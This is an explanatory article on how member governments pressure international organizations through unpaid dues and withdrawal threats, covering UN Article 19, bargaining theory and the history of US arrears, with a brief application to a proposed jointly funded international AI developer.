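# Withdrawal threats and unpaid dues as leverage over international organizations, and what they imply for a joint AI developer

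## How international organizations are funded, and how a member can withhold money or leave

International organizations such as the United Nations (UN) cannot levy taxes. Most get their money from member governments, and a few of those governments usually supply a large part of it. The United States and China together account for about 42 percent of the UN's regular budget, according to Dunyo's *UN Warns of Possible Funding Shortfall in September*. A government in that position can press the organization in ways that a small member cannot, by withholding money, threatening to leave, or leaving. How well this works depends in part on the rules about who owes what, and on what happens to a member that stops paying.

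### Assessed and voluntary contributions

An assessed contribution is a payment that a member owes as a condition of membership, with the amount set by an agreed formula. Article 17 of the UN Charter, the organization's founding treaty, requires members to cover its expenses in shares set by the General Assembly, where each member has one vote. At the start of each year the secretary-general sends every government a letter stating its share of the regular budget, which is due within thirty days, according to the International Peace Institute's *Financing the United Nations Secretariat* (2020). Most governments miss that date. In 2026, 55 of the 193 members paid in full within the thirty days. By the end of April the UN had collected 51.4 percent of the year's $3.3 billion, a UN official reported in the United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026).

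Assessed contributions that are due and unpaid are called arrears. Many have innocent causes, such as a war or a national budget that passes late in the year. Others result from withholding, in which a government deliberately refuses to pay, either to object to something or to obtain a change.

A voluntary contribution is a payment that a member chooses to make. The children's fund UNICEF and the World Food Programme depend entirely on such payments. A government can end a voluntary contribution without owing anything or needing a legal argument, whereas withholding an assessed contribution breaks a treaty obligation and runs up a debt. Donors also often earmark voluntary contributions, specifying what the organization must spend them on, which lets them steer its work without making any threat.

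Until recently, unpaid dues also reduced the UN's income in later years. The rules required the UN to credit unspent money against members' future bills, even if it was unspent only because members had never paid it. When late payments left the UN short of cash, it had to underspend, and the resulting credits cut the next year's income. UN officials expected to return about $1.3 billion this way in 2027. The General Assembly overhauled the rule on 30 June 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026) judged that severe funding problems remained.

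### The scale of assessments

The scale of assessments is the table that sets each member's percentage share. The UN bases its scale on members' capacity to pay, and the General Assembly revises it every three years. The United Nations' *Committee on Contributions* page lists the elements of the scale for 2025–2027.

The calculation starts from each country's gross national income, averaged over three years and over six. Countries with heavy foreign debt get a deduction. Countries whose income per head is below the world average also get a discount equal to 80 percent of the gap. If a country's income per head is half the world average, for example, the formula excludes 40 percent of its income, and richer members pay the difference. Every member pays at least 0.001 percent of the budget and at most 22 percent, or at most 0.01 percent if it is one of the least developed countries.

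On the 2026 figures, the minimum contribution is about $33,000 and the maximum is a little over $700 million. Only the United States is rich enough to reach the maximum, and the other members cover what the cap saves it. One argument for the cap is that an organization should not depend too heavily on one member. Even with the cap, it still depends heavily on the United States, whose 22 percent share equals the minimum contributions of 22,000 members.

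The United Nations bills its members separately for peacekeeping. The rates start from the regular scale, with discounts for poorer members, according to a United Nations assessment document. The five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) pay extra to cover the discounts. Nearly every peacekeeping mission is billed separately, so a government can pay for the missions it likes and skip the rest. For this reason, the UN analyst Eugene Chen, writing as casquebleu, described the American approach as à la carte in *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?* (2025). Another, much smaller account pays for international criminal tribunals.

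### Article 19: the penalty for not paying

Under Article 19, the Charter's main penalty for non-payment, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears equal or exceed the contributions due for the preceding two full years. The Assembly may let the member vote anyway if the failure to pay is due to conditions beyond the member's control.

Suppose that a member's bill is 100 a year. Its limit is then 200, and it can do the following:

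| Year | Bill | Payment | Owed at year's end | Limit | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 | Kept |
| 2 | 100 | 1 | 199 | 200 | Kept |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 199 | 200 | Kept |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 199 | 200 | Kept |

From year 3 onward, this member pays the same as a member in good standing. It never repays the 199, and the UN charges no interest. Under Article 19, a member can therefore withhold almost two years of dues once, and after that it must pay each year's bill or lose its vote. casquebleu made the same point about the United States in 2025, when its debt was nearing the limit. The United States paid $725 million in September 2026 and so kept its vote for 2027, according to UNN's *США погасили частину боргу перед ООН, щоб не втратити право голосу* (2026).

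The limit also rises and falls with the member's bill. If the bill falls from 100 to 85, then two years later the limit is 170, and the member must pay off a little more than 29 of its old debt to keep its vote. Budget cuts can therefore force a member just under the limit to pay off old debt. The UN's regular budget for 2026 was 15 percent smaller than the one for 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform*.

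Some governments appear to pay just enough to stay under the Article 19 limit, the level of arrears at which a member can lose its vote in the General Assembly. The UN Secretary-General's *Application of Article 19 of the Charter of the United Nations* (2002) shows that on 1 January 2001 Brazil owed $47.5 million, which was $25,816 below its limit. Iran was below its limit by $23,863 and Peru by $16,840. It seems unlikely that all three came so close by chance.

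The date of the test also matters, because the UN compares debts with limits only once a year, on 1 January. On 1 January 2001 the United States owed $1.32 billion, below its limit of $1.62 billion. By 1 July new bills had raised its debt to $1.95 billion, about $54 million over what the limit would have been on that date. American payments and credits in the second half of the year came to $1.57 billion. The secretary-general warned against reading too much into such comparisons, since members might have paid on a different schedule if the UN had tested them twice a year.

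The United Nations' *Article 19*, an official record of practice under the rule, confirms that the test covers peacekeeping debts as well as debts to the regular budget. The member loses only its vote in the Assembly, so a permanent member of the Security Council would keep its vote and veto in the Council. The UN can also expel a member that persistently violates the Charter, but only on the Security Council's recommendation, which a permanent member could block.

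Article 19 works against most members. At the start of 2001, 45 countries, most of them small or poor, were over their arrears limits. By the end of December, enough had paid to bring the number down to 14. Eighteen members asked for exemptions in the second half of the 1990s, citing economic trouble, political instability or natural disasters. The Assembly's decisions on such requests were partly political. Iraq argued that UN sanctions had left it unable to pay, and the Assembly's budget committee voted 48 to 3 to end debate on its request. South Africa, newly returned after apartheid, asked the Assembly to cancel its bills for 1974 to 1994. The Assembly agreed, passed the cost to the other members, and declared that the decision set no precedent.

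### Leaving

A member that withholds money remains a member. Leaving takes three steps. A government says it may leave (a withdrawal threat), formally announces that it will (notice), and stops being a member when the notice period ends (exit). The notice period often lasts one or two years, during which the member normally keeps its seat and still owes dues, and there is still time to bargain.

The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, required a departing member to give two years' notice and to have met its obligations before leaving. The International Labour Organization also requires two years' notice, along with full payment of dues. A NATO member can leave after one year's notice.

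Some founding treaties, including the UN Charter and the constitution of the World Health Organization, contain no withdrawal clause. The Charter's drafters had seen Japan, Germany and Italy leave the League of Nations, and many of them thought a clause would invite threats to withdraw. But they recorded in 1945 that the UN would not force a member to stay if exceptional circumstances drove it to leave. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) now partly fills the gap. It allows a state to leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and the state must give twelve months' notice.

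The lack of a withdrawal clause makes leaving legally doubtful but does little to prevent it, since nobody can force a government to attend or pay. Only Indonesia has tried to leave the UN. It announced its departure in January 1965 and came back in September 1966, and the UN treated the absence as a pause in cooperation.

### The Soviet and French refusal to pay for peacekeeping

When Indonesia left, the General Assembly was facing its first serious test of Article 19 and had avoided almost all votes since the start of December.

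The UN sent peacekeeping forces to the Middle East after the Suez crisis of 1956 and to the Congo in 1960. The General Assembly divided the costs among all members. The Soviet Union refused to pay for either operation, and France refused to pay for the one in the Congo. In December 1961 the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether these costs were "expenses of the Organization" that members had to share.

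The Court answered yes in July 1962, by nine votes to five. The summary of the International Court of Justice's *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962) gives its reasoning. Those who objected to paying argued that "expenses" meant only the cost of running the organization from day to day. The Court replied that the Charter's drafters had written "administrative budgets" elsewhere in the same article and would have used that phrase here if they had meant only those costs. It added that the Assembly had been voting money for unforeseen peace and security costs since 1947.

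A more fundamental objection was that peace and security belonged to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union and France each had a veto, so the Assembly had no authority to bill members for the two operations. The Court held that the Council's responsibility was "primary" but not exclusive. Only the Council could order coercive action against a state, and neither operation involved such action.

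The Charter provided for special agreements between members and the Council on supplying forces, which might have settled who paid. No such agreements had been concluded, but the Court held that their absence could not leave the Council powerless in an emergency. It also presumed that spending was valid if it served one of the UN's purposes, and held that even a decision by the wrong UN body could create a genuine expense. On this reasoning, a member that disliked an operation still owed its share.

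The five dissenters included the Soviet and French judges. The opinion was advisory and so not binding by itself. The Assembly voted to accept it in December 1962, but the Soviet Union and France still did not pay.

By the time the Assembly's nineteenth session opened on 1 December 1964, the Soviet Union had passed the two-year limit and France was close to it. The United States held that Article 19 now applied automatically, while the Soviet Union held that it owed nothing and so had no arrears. Any ordinary vote would have required a decision on whether to count the Soviet ballot, so members agreed to take up only business that could pass without objection. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, complained that postponing the important political questions would amount to accepting the American position.

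The arrangement was meant to last for the general debate but continued after it. Early in 1965, Secretary-General U Thant said he thought all members agreed that a confrontation over Article 19 should be avoided (UN General Assembly, *Statement by the Secretary-General*). On 10 February the Assembly filled six seats on its Economic and Social Council by private consultation. The United Nations list of resolutions marks that month's entries "without vote".

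Albania tried to break the arrangement at the UN General Assembly's *1330th Plenary Meeting* (1965), on 18 February, when its delegate demanded a roll-call vote on returning to normal work. The president, Alex Quaison-Sackey of Ghana, ruled that the Assembly had already decided to proceed without voting, and Albania challenged the ruling. The Saudi delegate complained that the small countries had been "muzzled" for the whole session. Members then voted only on the challenge, and upheld the president. The United States did not contest the Soviet Union's vote because it considered the matter procedural. The Assembly set up a committee on peacekeeping and adjourned.

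The dispute ended on 1 September 1965, at the UN General Assembly's *1331st Plenary Meeting* (1965). Members adopted the committee's consensus that the Assembly would work normally again and that nobody would raise Article 19 over the Middle East and Congo operations. Voluntary contributions would cover the budget shortfall, and rich countries were expected to give substantially. Two weeks earlier, US ambassador Arthur Goldberg had told the committee that his government would not block the consensus. But he added that if other members could make exceptions to collective financial responsibility, the United States reserved the right to do the same. The United States has withheld parts of its dues since the 1980s.

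The debtors thus kept their votes without paying, even though the Charter's text, a court opinion and an Assembly resolution all supported the case against them. Albania's delegate attributed this to American weakness, saying that Washington's bluff had failed because most members would not support the penalty. Others feared that the Soviet Union would leave if it lost its vote, and that the UN would be worth much less without it. Both explanations could be true, since this fear was a good reason not to support the penalty. One Cold War episode involving two permanent members of the Security Council is too little evidence for a general rule. But dozens of small states have since had to pay up or lose their votes, and the contrast suggests that a penalty may go unused against a member that the others need too much to risk losing.

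### A joint AI developer

The same problem could arise in a joint AI developer, which so far exists only as a proposal. Several governments would own and fund it, and it would build the most advanced AI systems, in some plans as the only body allowed to. Training and operating those systems would take an enormous number of specialized chips and the electricity to run them. Few governments could pay for much of this, so a few would probably cover most of the cost. The founders could write a scale of assessments, a notice period and a rule like Article 19 into the treaty, but the other members would still have to be willing to enforce those rules against a government whose money, and perhaps chips, the developer needed to keep working. That government might also be able to build advanced AI by itself, and would then lose less by leaving.

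## Bargaining theory: when a threat to leave or stop paying should work

Much of the theory of leaving organizations goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm or organization that people rely on gets worse, they can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Customers of a shop usually leave, while members of a political party are more likely to complain first. Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organization, makes people slower to leave and gives complaints more time to work.

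Exit and voice affect each other. Leaders can easily ignore people who have nowhere else to go, so the possibility of exit gives complaints some force. But if leaving is very easy, the most dissatisfied members may leave early, and the organization loses the people who would have pushed hardest for change.

Governments use voice constantly, by voting, arguing and making private deals. According to *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025), exit often follows when these methods fail. It then serves as brinkmanship, in which the dissatisfied government tries to show the other members that its departure would hurt them more than changing the organization would.

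Hirschman's scheme has been hard to test. *Exit, voice and loyalty* (2000), a review of the research that followed his book, called the results "somewhat disappointing" because the scheme is more complicated than it looks. Other political scientists have restated it using game theory. Clark, Golder and Golder's *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (2017) presents a version meant to cover most political situations. In Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, leaving is costly, and an organization's leaders can prevent it by changing policy. Voice gives members a share of the gain from avoiding an exit.

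### A worked example

Suppose an organization has one large contributor and several smaller members. Under the current rules, membership is worth 10 to the contributor and 20 to the others combined. The units are arbitrary and cover everything the governments care about, including money, influence and prestige. The contributor demands new rules that would give it 14 and the others 16, and threatens to leave if they refuse. If it left, it would have 7 and the others 12. These are the parties' outside options, meaning what each would have if cooperation broke down.

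The others would rather concede, which is worth 16 to them, than lose the contributor, which is worth 12. But they can also refuse. The contributor would then choose between leaving, which is worth 7 to it, and staying on the current terms, which is worth 10, so it would stay. Its threat is not credible, because the others have no reason to believe that it would leave.

Now suppose that the contributor's leader would gain 4 at home from leaving, perhaps because many voters dislike the organization. The organization is no better or worse than before, but leaving is now worth 11 to the contributor and staying without a concession is worth only 10, so the threat is credible. The others concede, because they get 16 if they do and 12 if the contributor leaves.

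Economists call this rule the outside option principle. Cunyat (1998), in *Strategic Negotiations and Outside Options*, defines it as the principle that only credible outside options affect the outcome of a negotiation. A simpler approach guarantees each side its outside option and splits the rest. In the first version of the example, the outside options add up to 19 and cooperation produces 30. Splitting the remaining 11 evenly would give the contributor 12.5, even though it did not intend to leave. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, compared the two approaches in the laboratory and found that the outside option principle predicted the results well.

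A credible threat may still win less than the contributor demands. If leaving is worth 11 to the contributor, an offer slightly above 11 should be enough to keep the contributor in, and the others would keep almost 19. The others have to give up the full 4 only if the contributor can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand. Any division that gives the contributor more than 11 and the others more than 12 is better for both sides than a breakup, so the contributor could end up anywhere between 11 and 18.

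Theory does not always narrow such a range. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, studied a seller who can trade with either of two buyers. If one buyer values the good at 100 and the other at 40, the outside option principle predicts a price of about 50, because the second buyer's best offer is too low to matter. If the second buyer values it at 70, the predicted price is about 70. But Abreu and Manea showed that patient, rational bargainers could also settle on any price from 50 to 100, possibly after a costly delay.

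### Two defenses

The example suggests that the other members can protect themselves by making departure worse for the contributor or less harmful to themselves. The table shows both defenses, along with a case in which the contributor would leave even if the others met its demand. It assumes the demand for 14 is take-it-or-leave-it.

| Situation | Contributor stays on current terms | Contributor leaves | Others if they concede and it stays | Others if it leaves | Result |
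|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gain at home from leaving | 10 | 7 | 16 | 12 | Others refuse; contributor stays |
| Gain of 4 at home | 10 | 11 | 16 | 12 | Others concede; contributor stays |
| Gain of 4, but leaving costs 2 more | 10 | 9 | 16 | 12 | Others refuse; contributor stays |
| Gain of 4, but others have prepared | 10 | 11 | 16 | 17 | Others refuse; contributor leaves |
| Gain of 8 at home | 10 | 15 | 16 | 12 | Contributor leaves even if offered 14 |

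The first defense makes the threat unbelievable. Leaving is worth 11 to the contributor and staying is worth 10, so any added loss from leaving greater than 1 makes staying the better choice. The founders might write such a loss into the treaty, for example by making a departing member give up its share of jointly owned facilities. Countries that leave also lose in ways that no treaty imposes. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that when a country leaves an international organization, political risk firms are more likely to downgrade it, other governments are less likely to sign treaties with it, and it is less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. These losses probably matter less to the largest contributors. The United States, for instance, already has a permanent seat on the Council.

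Making it harder to leave can also discourage governments from joining. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue that governments that expect to be outvoted want a right to leave as insurance. A rich country that pays most of the budget can be in this position too, if the other members outvote it. In their model, the majority can adopt policies that benefit itself at the minority's expense, and the minority's right to leave limits how much it can lose. In the first version of the example, the contributor is 3 better off inside than outside, so the other members could impose losses of up to 3 before it left. If leaving meant losing 2 more, they could impose up to 5. A government that foresaw this might demand an easier exit or refuse to join.

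The second defense is to prepare for the contributor's departure, for example by building up a reserve fund or finding other donors. If the others would have 17 without the contributor, they will refuse a demand that leaves them with 16. But the contributor still prefers the 11 it gets by leaving to the 10 it gets by staying, so it leaves. Preparation protects the others from the demand but doesn't prevent the departure, and they end up with 17 instead of their original 20.

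A smaller concession could still make both sides better off. The contributor would stay for slightly more than 11, and the others could offer it up to 13 before they would do better without it. Preparation cuts the largest concession worth making from 8 to 3. Buying off the contributor stops being worthwhile only if the others would have 19 or more without it. The contributor also has to know about the preparations. Otherwise it may demand more than the others will now concede, and then have to choose between leaving and backing down.

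### When the contributor wants to leave anyway

A threat can also fail because leaving is worth too much to the contributor. If its leader would gain 8 at home from leaving, leaving is worth 15 in total, and an offer of 14 will not keep it. The others could offer more, since they would accept any deal that leaves them more than 12. But if the gain at home were 12, leaving would be worth 19. Keeping the contributor would then leave the others with less than 11, which is below the 12 they need, so they would do better to let it go.

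Threats to leave therefore work best when a government is dissatisfied enough to go but would stay in return for something the other members are willing to give. This is hard to judge from outside, because a government that has already decided to leave may make the same complaints as one that wants reform. If its leader gains from the act of leaving, addressing the complaints will not reduce that gain. The others could change the rules and still lose the contributor, so it makes sense for them to make any concession conditional on continued membership.

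It can be hard to tell which states will carry out a threat to leave, as a case from the League of Nations shows. In June 1926 Brazil and Spain both announced that they would withdraw because the League planned to give Germany a permanent seat on its Council and deny them the same status. Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* recounts that both were offered "semi-permanent" seats, which they could have kept for as long as the League's Assembly continued to elect them. Both found the offer unacceptable. Spain later reversed its decision to withdraw, while Brazil left and never returned.

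### How easily members can replace the organization

The example takes the outside options as given. Lipscy, a political scientist, tries to explain why they are better in some fields than in others. He compares international organizations to firms, whose behavior depends on how much competition they face. Many kinds of donor can give development aid effectively, including single governments, private charities and regional banks. A government that dislikes one aid organization can send its money elsewhere, so its threat to leave is credible. Organizations in such fields have to adjust to their members' demands or risk losing members.

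Lending to countries in a financial crisis is different because it requires a great deal of money at short notice, access to sensitive information, and a broad membership, which gives the lender political cover when it imposes unpopular conditions. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has all three, and a rival would be hard to build. Dissatisfied members therefore have no good alternative, and the IMF can resist change for a long time without losing them.

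Japan put similar pressure on both kinds of organization. In the early 1980s it had the world's second-largest economy but ranked only fifth in voting power at the IMF. It demanded more votes, more Japanese staff and more recognition for its ideas about development at both the IMF and the World Bank, which lends for development, and threatened to withhold money if it did not get them. Lipscy found that Japan achieved its aims much faster at the World Bank. The comparison is useful because the same government was making the same demands at about the same time. *Explaining Institutional Change*, which sets out the same theory, relies on the features that the two institutions share. Still, a comparison of two institutions cannot rule out every other explanation.

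Two further cases fit the theory, both from development aid, where Lipscy expects alternatives to be plentiful. The United States won more favorable voting rules at the International Fund for Agricultural Development by threatening to withdraw funding, according to *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*, a Stanford News Service interview with Lipscy. China, dissatisfied with the existing development banks, helped create a new one, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank.

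Lipscy's theory mainly concerns the outside option of the member making the threat, which is separate from how badly the other members need that member. An organization might have no rivals and still depend on one government for most of its money. That government would lose a lot by leaving, but if it had strong domestic reasons to leave anyway, the others would have to take its threat seriously.

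### Informal control

A powerful member may not need to threaten anyone. The United States has only about 17 percent of the votes at the IMF, yet the political scientist Randall Stone argues in *Controlling Institutions* that it can control the organization when the stakes are high. In his account, states with attractive outside options cannot commit to rules that would hurt them when they care intensely about the result, because everyone knows they could do better by ignoring the rules or going elsewhere. Weaker states can commit more believably because they have less to gain from breaking the rules.

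Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, describes the result as an exchange that is rarely explicit. Normally, the organization follows its formal rules, which give weaker members more say than their wealth or power would justify. When a powerful member's vital interests are at stake, the others let it take temporary control, usually through informal means such as lobbying the organization's management. The powerful member accepts the formal rules because it can get around them when it most needs to.

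This arrangement lasts only if weaker members are better off staying, because they can leave too. If a powerful state intervenes too often, the organization loses legitimacy and becomes less useful to everyone, including that state. The rules therefore need to discourage routine interference, usually through bad publicity, without making it so difficult to interfere that the powerful member loses interest. Stone argues that courts are harder to influence informally than managers with wide discretion, because judges have to give legal reasons for their decisions.

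Stone reports that Kleine, another contributor to the same journal issue, disputes how important power is in explaining informal control in the European Union. In her account, EU governments depart from the formal rules to help one another with political difficulties at home, while trying to discourage unjustified requests. If she is right, a government might win an exception because the others accept that it has a real problem, even if it has no good outside option.

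Stone argues that a powerful state gets the most from its outside option when it does not have to use that option openly. Similarly, in the model by Daßler and colleagues, the majority anticipates a possible exit and holds back, so nobody has to make a threat. Open threats may therefore be the cases in which quieter influence has already failed, and their success rate could understate the power of large contributors.

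### Withholding compared with exit

Withholding money is usually milder pressure than leaving. A government can withhold all of its dues or only the part that pays for a program it dislikes, and it can reverse the decision by paying. It also keeps its seat and, within limits such as Article 19, its vote. A government that leaves gives up its vote and most of its informal influence, and may have to negotiate to get back in. It can still change its mind until its notice period ends.

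A threat to withhold dues is easier to believe than a threat to leave, because withholding hurts the contributor less. Withholding also hurts the others less, at least at first. Suppose the contributor in the example has nothing to gain at home from leaving, but withholding part of its dues would give it 11 and leave the others with 18. It would rather withhold than pay in full, so the threat is credible. But the others will not accept 16 when refusing leaves them with 18. They might make a smaller concession that leaves them with more than 18.

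The pressure can grow as the debt does. If unpaid bills and canceled programs eventually reduced the others to 15, conceding 4 would become worthwhile. Rules on arrears such as Article 19 can limit this growth, so once a member that wants to keep its vote nears the limit, most of the pressure comes from debt it already owes.

Withholding assessed contributions breaks a legal obligation, whereas leaving under an exit clause is lawful. Daßler and colleagues argue that lawful exit does not harm a state's reputation for compliance, while von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that leaving does damage a state's reputation. Both could be right, since a government can follow every withdrawal rule and still seem a less reliable partner for the next treaty.

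### Repeated threats and repeated concessions

So far the example has assumed that everyone knows the numbers, but in practice the other members have to guess whether the contributor would really leave. If they concede, they will have 16. If they refuse, they will have 12 if the contributor leaves and 20 if it was bluffing. So they should concede only if they think it is more likely than not to leave.

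Repeated threats therefore lose force, because each time a government threatens to leave, is refused and stays, the others have more reason to think that it is bluffing. Even partial preparation for its departure makes it easier for them to refuse. If they would have 14 without the contributor, conceding makes sense only if the chance that it would leave exceeds two thirds.

Conceding also has risks. If everyone knew the numbers and they never changed, a concession would settle the matter, because a contributor with 14 inside and 11 outside would have no credible threat left. But when the others concede, they reveal how much they fear losing the contributor, which may encourage it to ask for more. Other members may also conclude that threats work. If one concession led to two more of the same size, the others would fall from 16 to 8, below the 12 they would have had by refusing at the start.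 It can therefore make sense to refuse a demand that would be worth accepting if no others followed.

### Limits of the theory

Nobody can observe the numbers in the example. Governments have reasons to exaggerate how willing they are to leave, and they may not know themselves until they have to decide. This makes it easy to explain any outcome afterwards by saying that the government must have valued the option it chose more than the alternative. The theory is more useful when the evidence about outside options comes from something other than the outcome. Lipscy's approach uses the amount of competition an organization faces, though this gives only a rough idea of how a particular government would choose.

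The example also treats each government as a single actor. Daßler and colleagues do the same, but note that a richer model would include individual leaders thinking about re-election. In many countries, the person who negotiates with an organization does not control the money. The US Congress, for example, has to approve the funds for American dues, and it may withhold money that the president wants to pay. A concession that satisfies the president may therefore not be enough to get the dues paid. But the president can also tell the other members, truthfully, that only a larger concession will persuade Congress, which could make the threat more believable than if the president alone controlled the money.

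## Case history: United States arrears to the United Nations, from the 1980s to 2026

The United States has used unpaid dues to pressure the UN since 1980. For most of that time Congress led the effort, often against the wishes of presidents who wanted to pay. Since 2025 the president himself has withheld most of the money.

### Early withholding and the Kassebaum amendment

At first Congress withheld small sums to object to particular programs. According to Bite's *United Nations System Funding* (2005), a report written for Congress, Congress refused to pay the American share of a UN unit on Palestinian rights, of projects that benefited the Palestine Liberation Organization, and of a conference center in Addis Ababa. This was unlikely to stop a program, because the shortfall was spread across the UN's whole budget. If a program cost $4 million and the United States refused to pay its quarter,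 the UN was $1 million short overall and could still run the program.

In 1985 Congress demanded a change in the UN's voting rules. The United States then paid 25 percent of the UN's regular budget but had only one of 159 votes in the General Assembly, where developing countries could easily outvote the large contributors on spending. An amendment named after Senator Nancy Kassebaum of Kansas, and often also after Representative Gerald Solomon of New York, would cut the American payment to 20 percent of the budget unless the UN gave members votes on budget matters in proportion to what they paid.

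Meeting that demand in full would have required amending the Charter, which gives each member one vote. Two thirds of the members would have had to approve and ratify the amendment, and most of them would have been voting to reduce their own power.

The other members offered less than the United States had demanded. On Japan's initiative, the Assembly had already asked a group of eighteen experts to review the UN's administration, and in December 1986 it adopted most of their proposals in resolution 41/213. Under the new procedure, the secretary-general presents an outline of the budget in advance, and a committee of member governments tries to agree on the total by consensus. The Assembly kept its formal power to decide by vote. In the same resolution, it also aimed to cut the UN's staff by about 15 percent over three years.

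Budgeting by consensus lets a large contributor block a budget increase, but only while the majority would rather reach agreement than outvote it. Bite reported in 2005 that the General Assembly had adopted its budgets by consensus since 1988, and that the UN secretariat had shrunk from about 12,000 staff in 1985 to fewer than 9,000.

So Congress got an informal veto instead of the weighted votes it had asked for, partly because Japan and other large contributors also wanted tighter budgets. In 1997 the House passed a new version of the withholding provision, which would have let the president withhold 20 percent of US funding for any UN body that abandoned consensus budgeting.

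### The peacekeeping cap and a disputed debt

After the Cold War the UN launched many new peacekeeping missions, and it charged the United States about 31 percent of their cost. Congress considered this too much and in 1994 passed a law capping American payments at 25 percent from October 1995, but the UN kept billing at its own rate. For every $1 billion of peacekeeping costs, it charged the United States about $310 million, received at most $250 million, and recorded the rest, about $60 million or more, as a debt.

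The United States did not accept that it owed this money, or the money it had withheld from programs it disliked. The two sides therefore never agreed on the total. The UN's figure on 1 January 2001 was $1.32 billion. A few years earlier the Clinton administration had put the debt at $1.021 billion, and Congress was willing to settle less than that. Bite, Browne and McHugh (1998), in *U.N. Funding, Payment of Arrears and Linkage to Reform*, show how it arrived at its number:

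| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debt according to the Clinton administration | $1,021 million |
| Less dues to the UN Industrial Development Organization, which the United States had left | $68 million |
| Less a tax credit that the administration had already used | $27 million |
| Debt that Congress would settle | $926 million |
| Less a sum that the UN owed the United States for peacekeeping, which the two would cancel against each other | $107 million |
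| Cash payment | $819 million |

Members of Congress wanted different things from the dispute. Bite and colleagues describe some who hoped to streamline the UN and others who wanted membership to cost less and did not much care how. Some bills proposed leaving all or part of the UN system, and others proposed paying everything. Foreign governments could not easily tell which concession, if any, would persuade a majority in Congress to pay.

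The debt also came close to the two-year limit in Article 19, which put the American vote in the General Assembly at risk. The danger was greatest in the late 1990s, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States paid $100 million in December 1999, just before the annual test on 1 January. A year later, its debt was about $300 million under the limit.

### The Helms–Biden law

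That $100 million was the first payment under the Helms-Biden Act. Jesse Helms, a Republican senator from North Carolina, chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and was one of the UN's harshest critics in Congress. Joe Biden was the committee's senior Democrat. In 1997 they agreed with the Clinton administration to pay the $926 million in stages, with conditions attached to each.

The agreement took more than two years to become law because House Republicans attached restrictions on foreign family planning groups involved in abortion. The dispute over these restrictions blocked the bill in 1997, and President Clinton threatened to veto it in 1998. The bill passed in November 1999, when he accepted a softer version of the restrictions. Because the dispute had nothing to do with the UN, no offer from other UN members could have shortened the delay.

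The payments went as follows:

| Installment | Main conditions | When the money became available |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | The UN had not taxed Americans, created a standing army, charged the United States interest on its debt, borrowed externally, or taken control of American parks or monuments | December 1999 |
| $475 million, plus cancellation of $107 million | The most that any member paid fell from 25 to 22 percent of the regular budget, and the American share of peacekeeping fell to 25 percent | October 2001, after Congress relaxed the peacekeeping condition |
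| $244 million | The UN still met the earlier conditions and carried out further budget and management reforms | After Congress eased the conditions in September 2002 |

The UN had already met the conditions for the $100 million. Almost no UN body could do anything on the list, apart from two small agencies that charged interest. Helms nevertheless said interference with American sovereignty was a potential problem, while Biden called the danger "basically zero." The list probably mattered more in Washington than at the UN, since it gave the UN's critics a reason to approve a payment that protected the American vote.

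The conditions for the $475 million were much harder to meet, because other governments would have to pay whatever the United States stopped paying. The 1998 version of the bill also required the UN to put the rest of the disputed debt into a separate account and promise not to count it under Article 19, so the other members would have given up their only real penalty for a debt they had not forgiven.

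### The deal of December 2000

The General Assembly was due to revise its scale of assessments at the end of 2000. Richard Holbrooke, the American ambassador, spent much of that year trying to persuade other governments to accept the lower ceiling. His case was awkward because the American economy was booming and the United States already paid less than its income would justify. Bite estimated that it would pay about 30 percent of the regular budget if there were no maximum or minimum shares.

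But the money on offer was large compared with the cost. The regular budget was then about $1.3 billion a year, so three percentage points came to roughly $38 million a year. The $475 million installment would cover about twelve years of that cost. The other members could fairly object that the United States already owed the money, but they had been saying so for years without getting paid.

Another obstacle was that governments had already planned their spending for 2001. Ted Turner, the founder of the news channel CNN, offered about $34 million of his own money to cover the gap for one year, so that other members would not have to start paying more until 2002. On 23 December 2000 the Assembly agreed to the new ceiling of 22 percent.

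The General Assembly did not agree to lower the American share of peacekeeping costs to 25 percent. The share fell to about 28 percent in 2001, with further reductions to come, and Congress had to decide whether to accept that. The Senate voted 99 to 0 to do so in February 2001, but the House delayed for months. In May, after the United States lost its seat on the UN Commission on Human Rights, the House voted to withhold the last $244 million until the United States regained the seat.

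After the attacks of September 11, the United States wanted the UN's support against terrorism. The House passed the Senate's bill within two weeks of the attacks, although the UN had made no new concession since December. President George W. Bush signed it on 5 October, which freed the $475 million and the $107 million credit.

Congress eased the terms for the last installment a year later, and for a time let the administration pay new peacekeeping bills in full. But at the end of 2004 the UN still counted $975 million in unpaid American dues, including $722.5 million for peacekeeping.

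### What the campaign won and what it cost

Lowering the ceiling by three percentage points saved the United States about $38 million in 2001 and saves it about $104 million on the 2026 budget. If the saving rose steadily between those years, it now totals roughly $1.8 billion, about twice the debt that Congress agreed to settle.

The American share of peacekeeping costs also fell, from about 31 percent to 26.14 percent in 2026, mostly because of the lower ceiling. Permanent members of the Security Council now pay a peacekeeping surcharge equal to about 19 percent of their regular shares, so with a ceiling of 25 percent the American rate would be nearly 30 percent. China's growth probably explains much of the rest of the fall, since the permanent members divide the surcharge among themselves and China now pays far more of it than it did in 2000.

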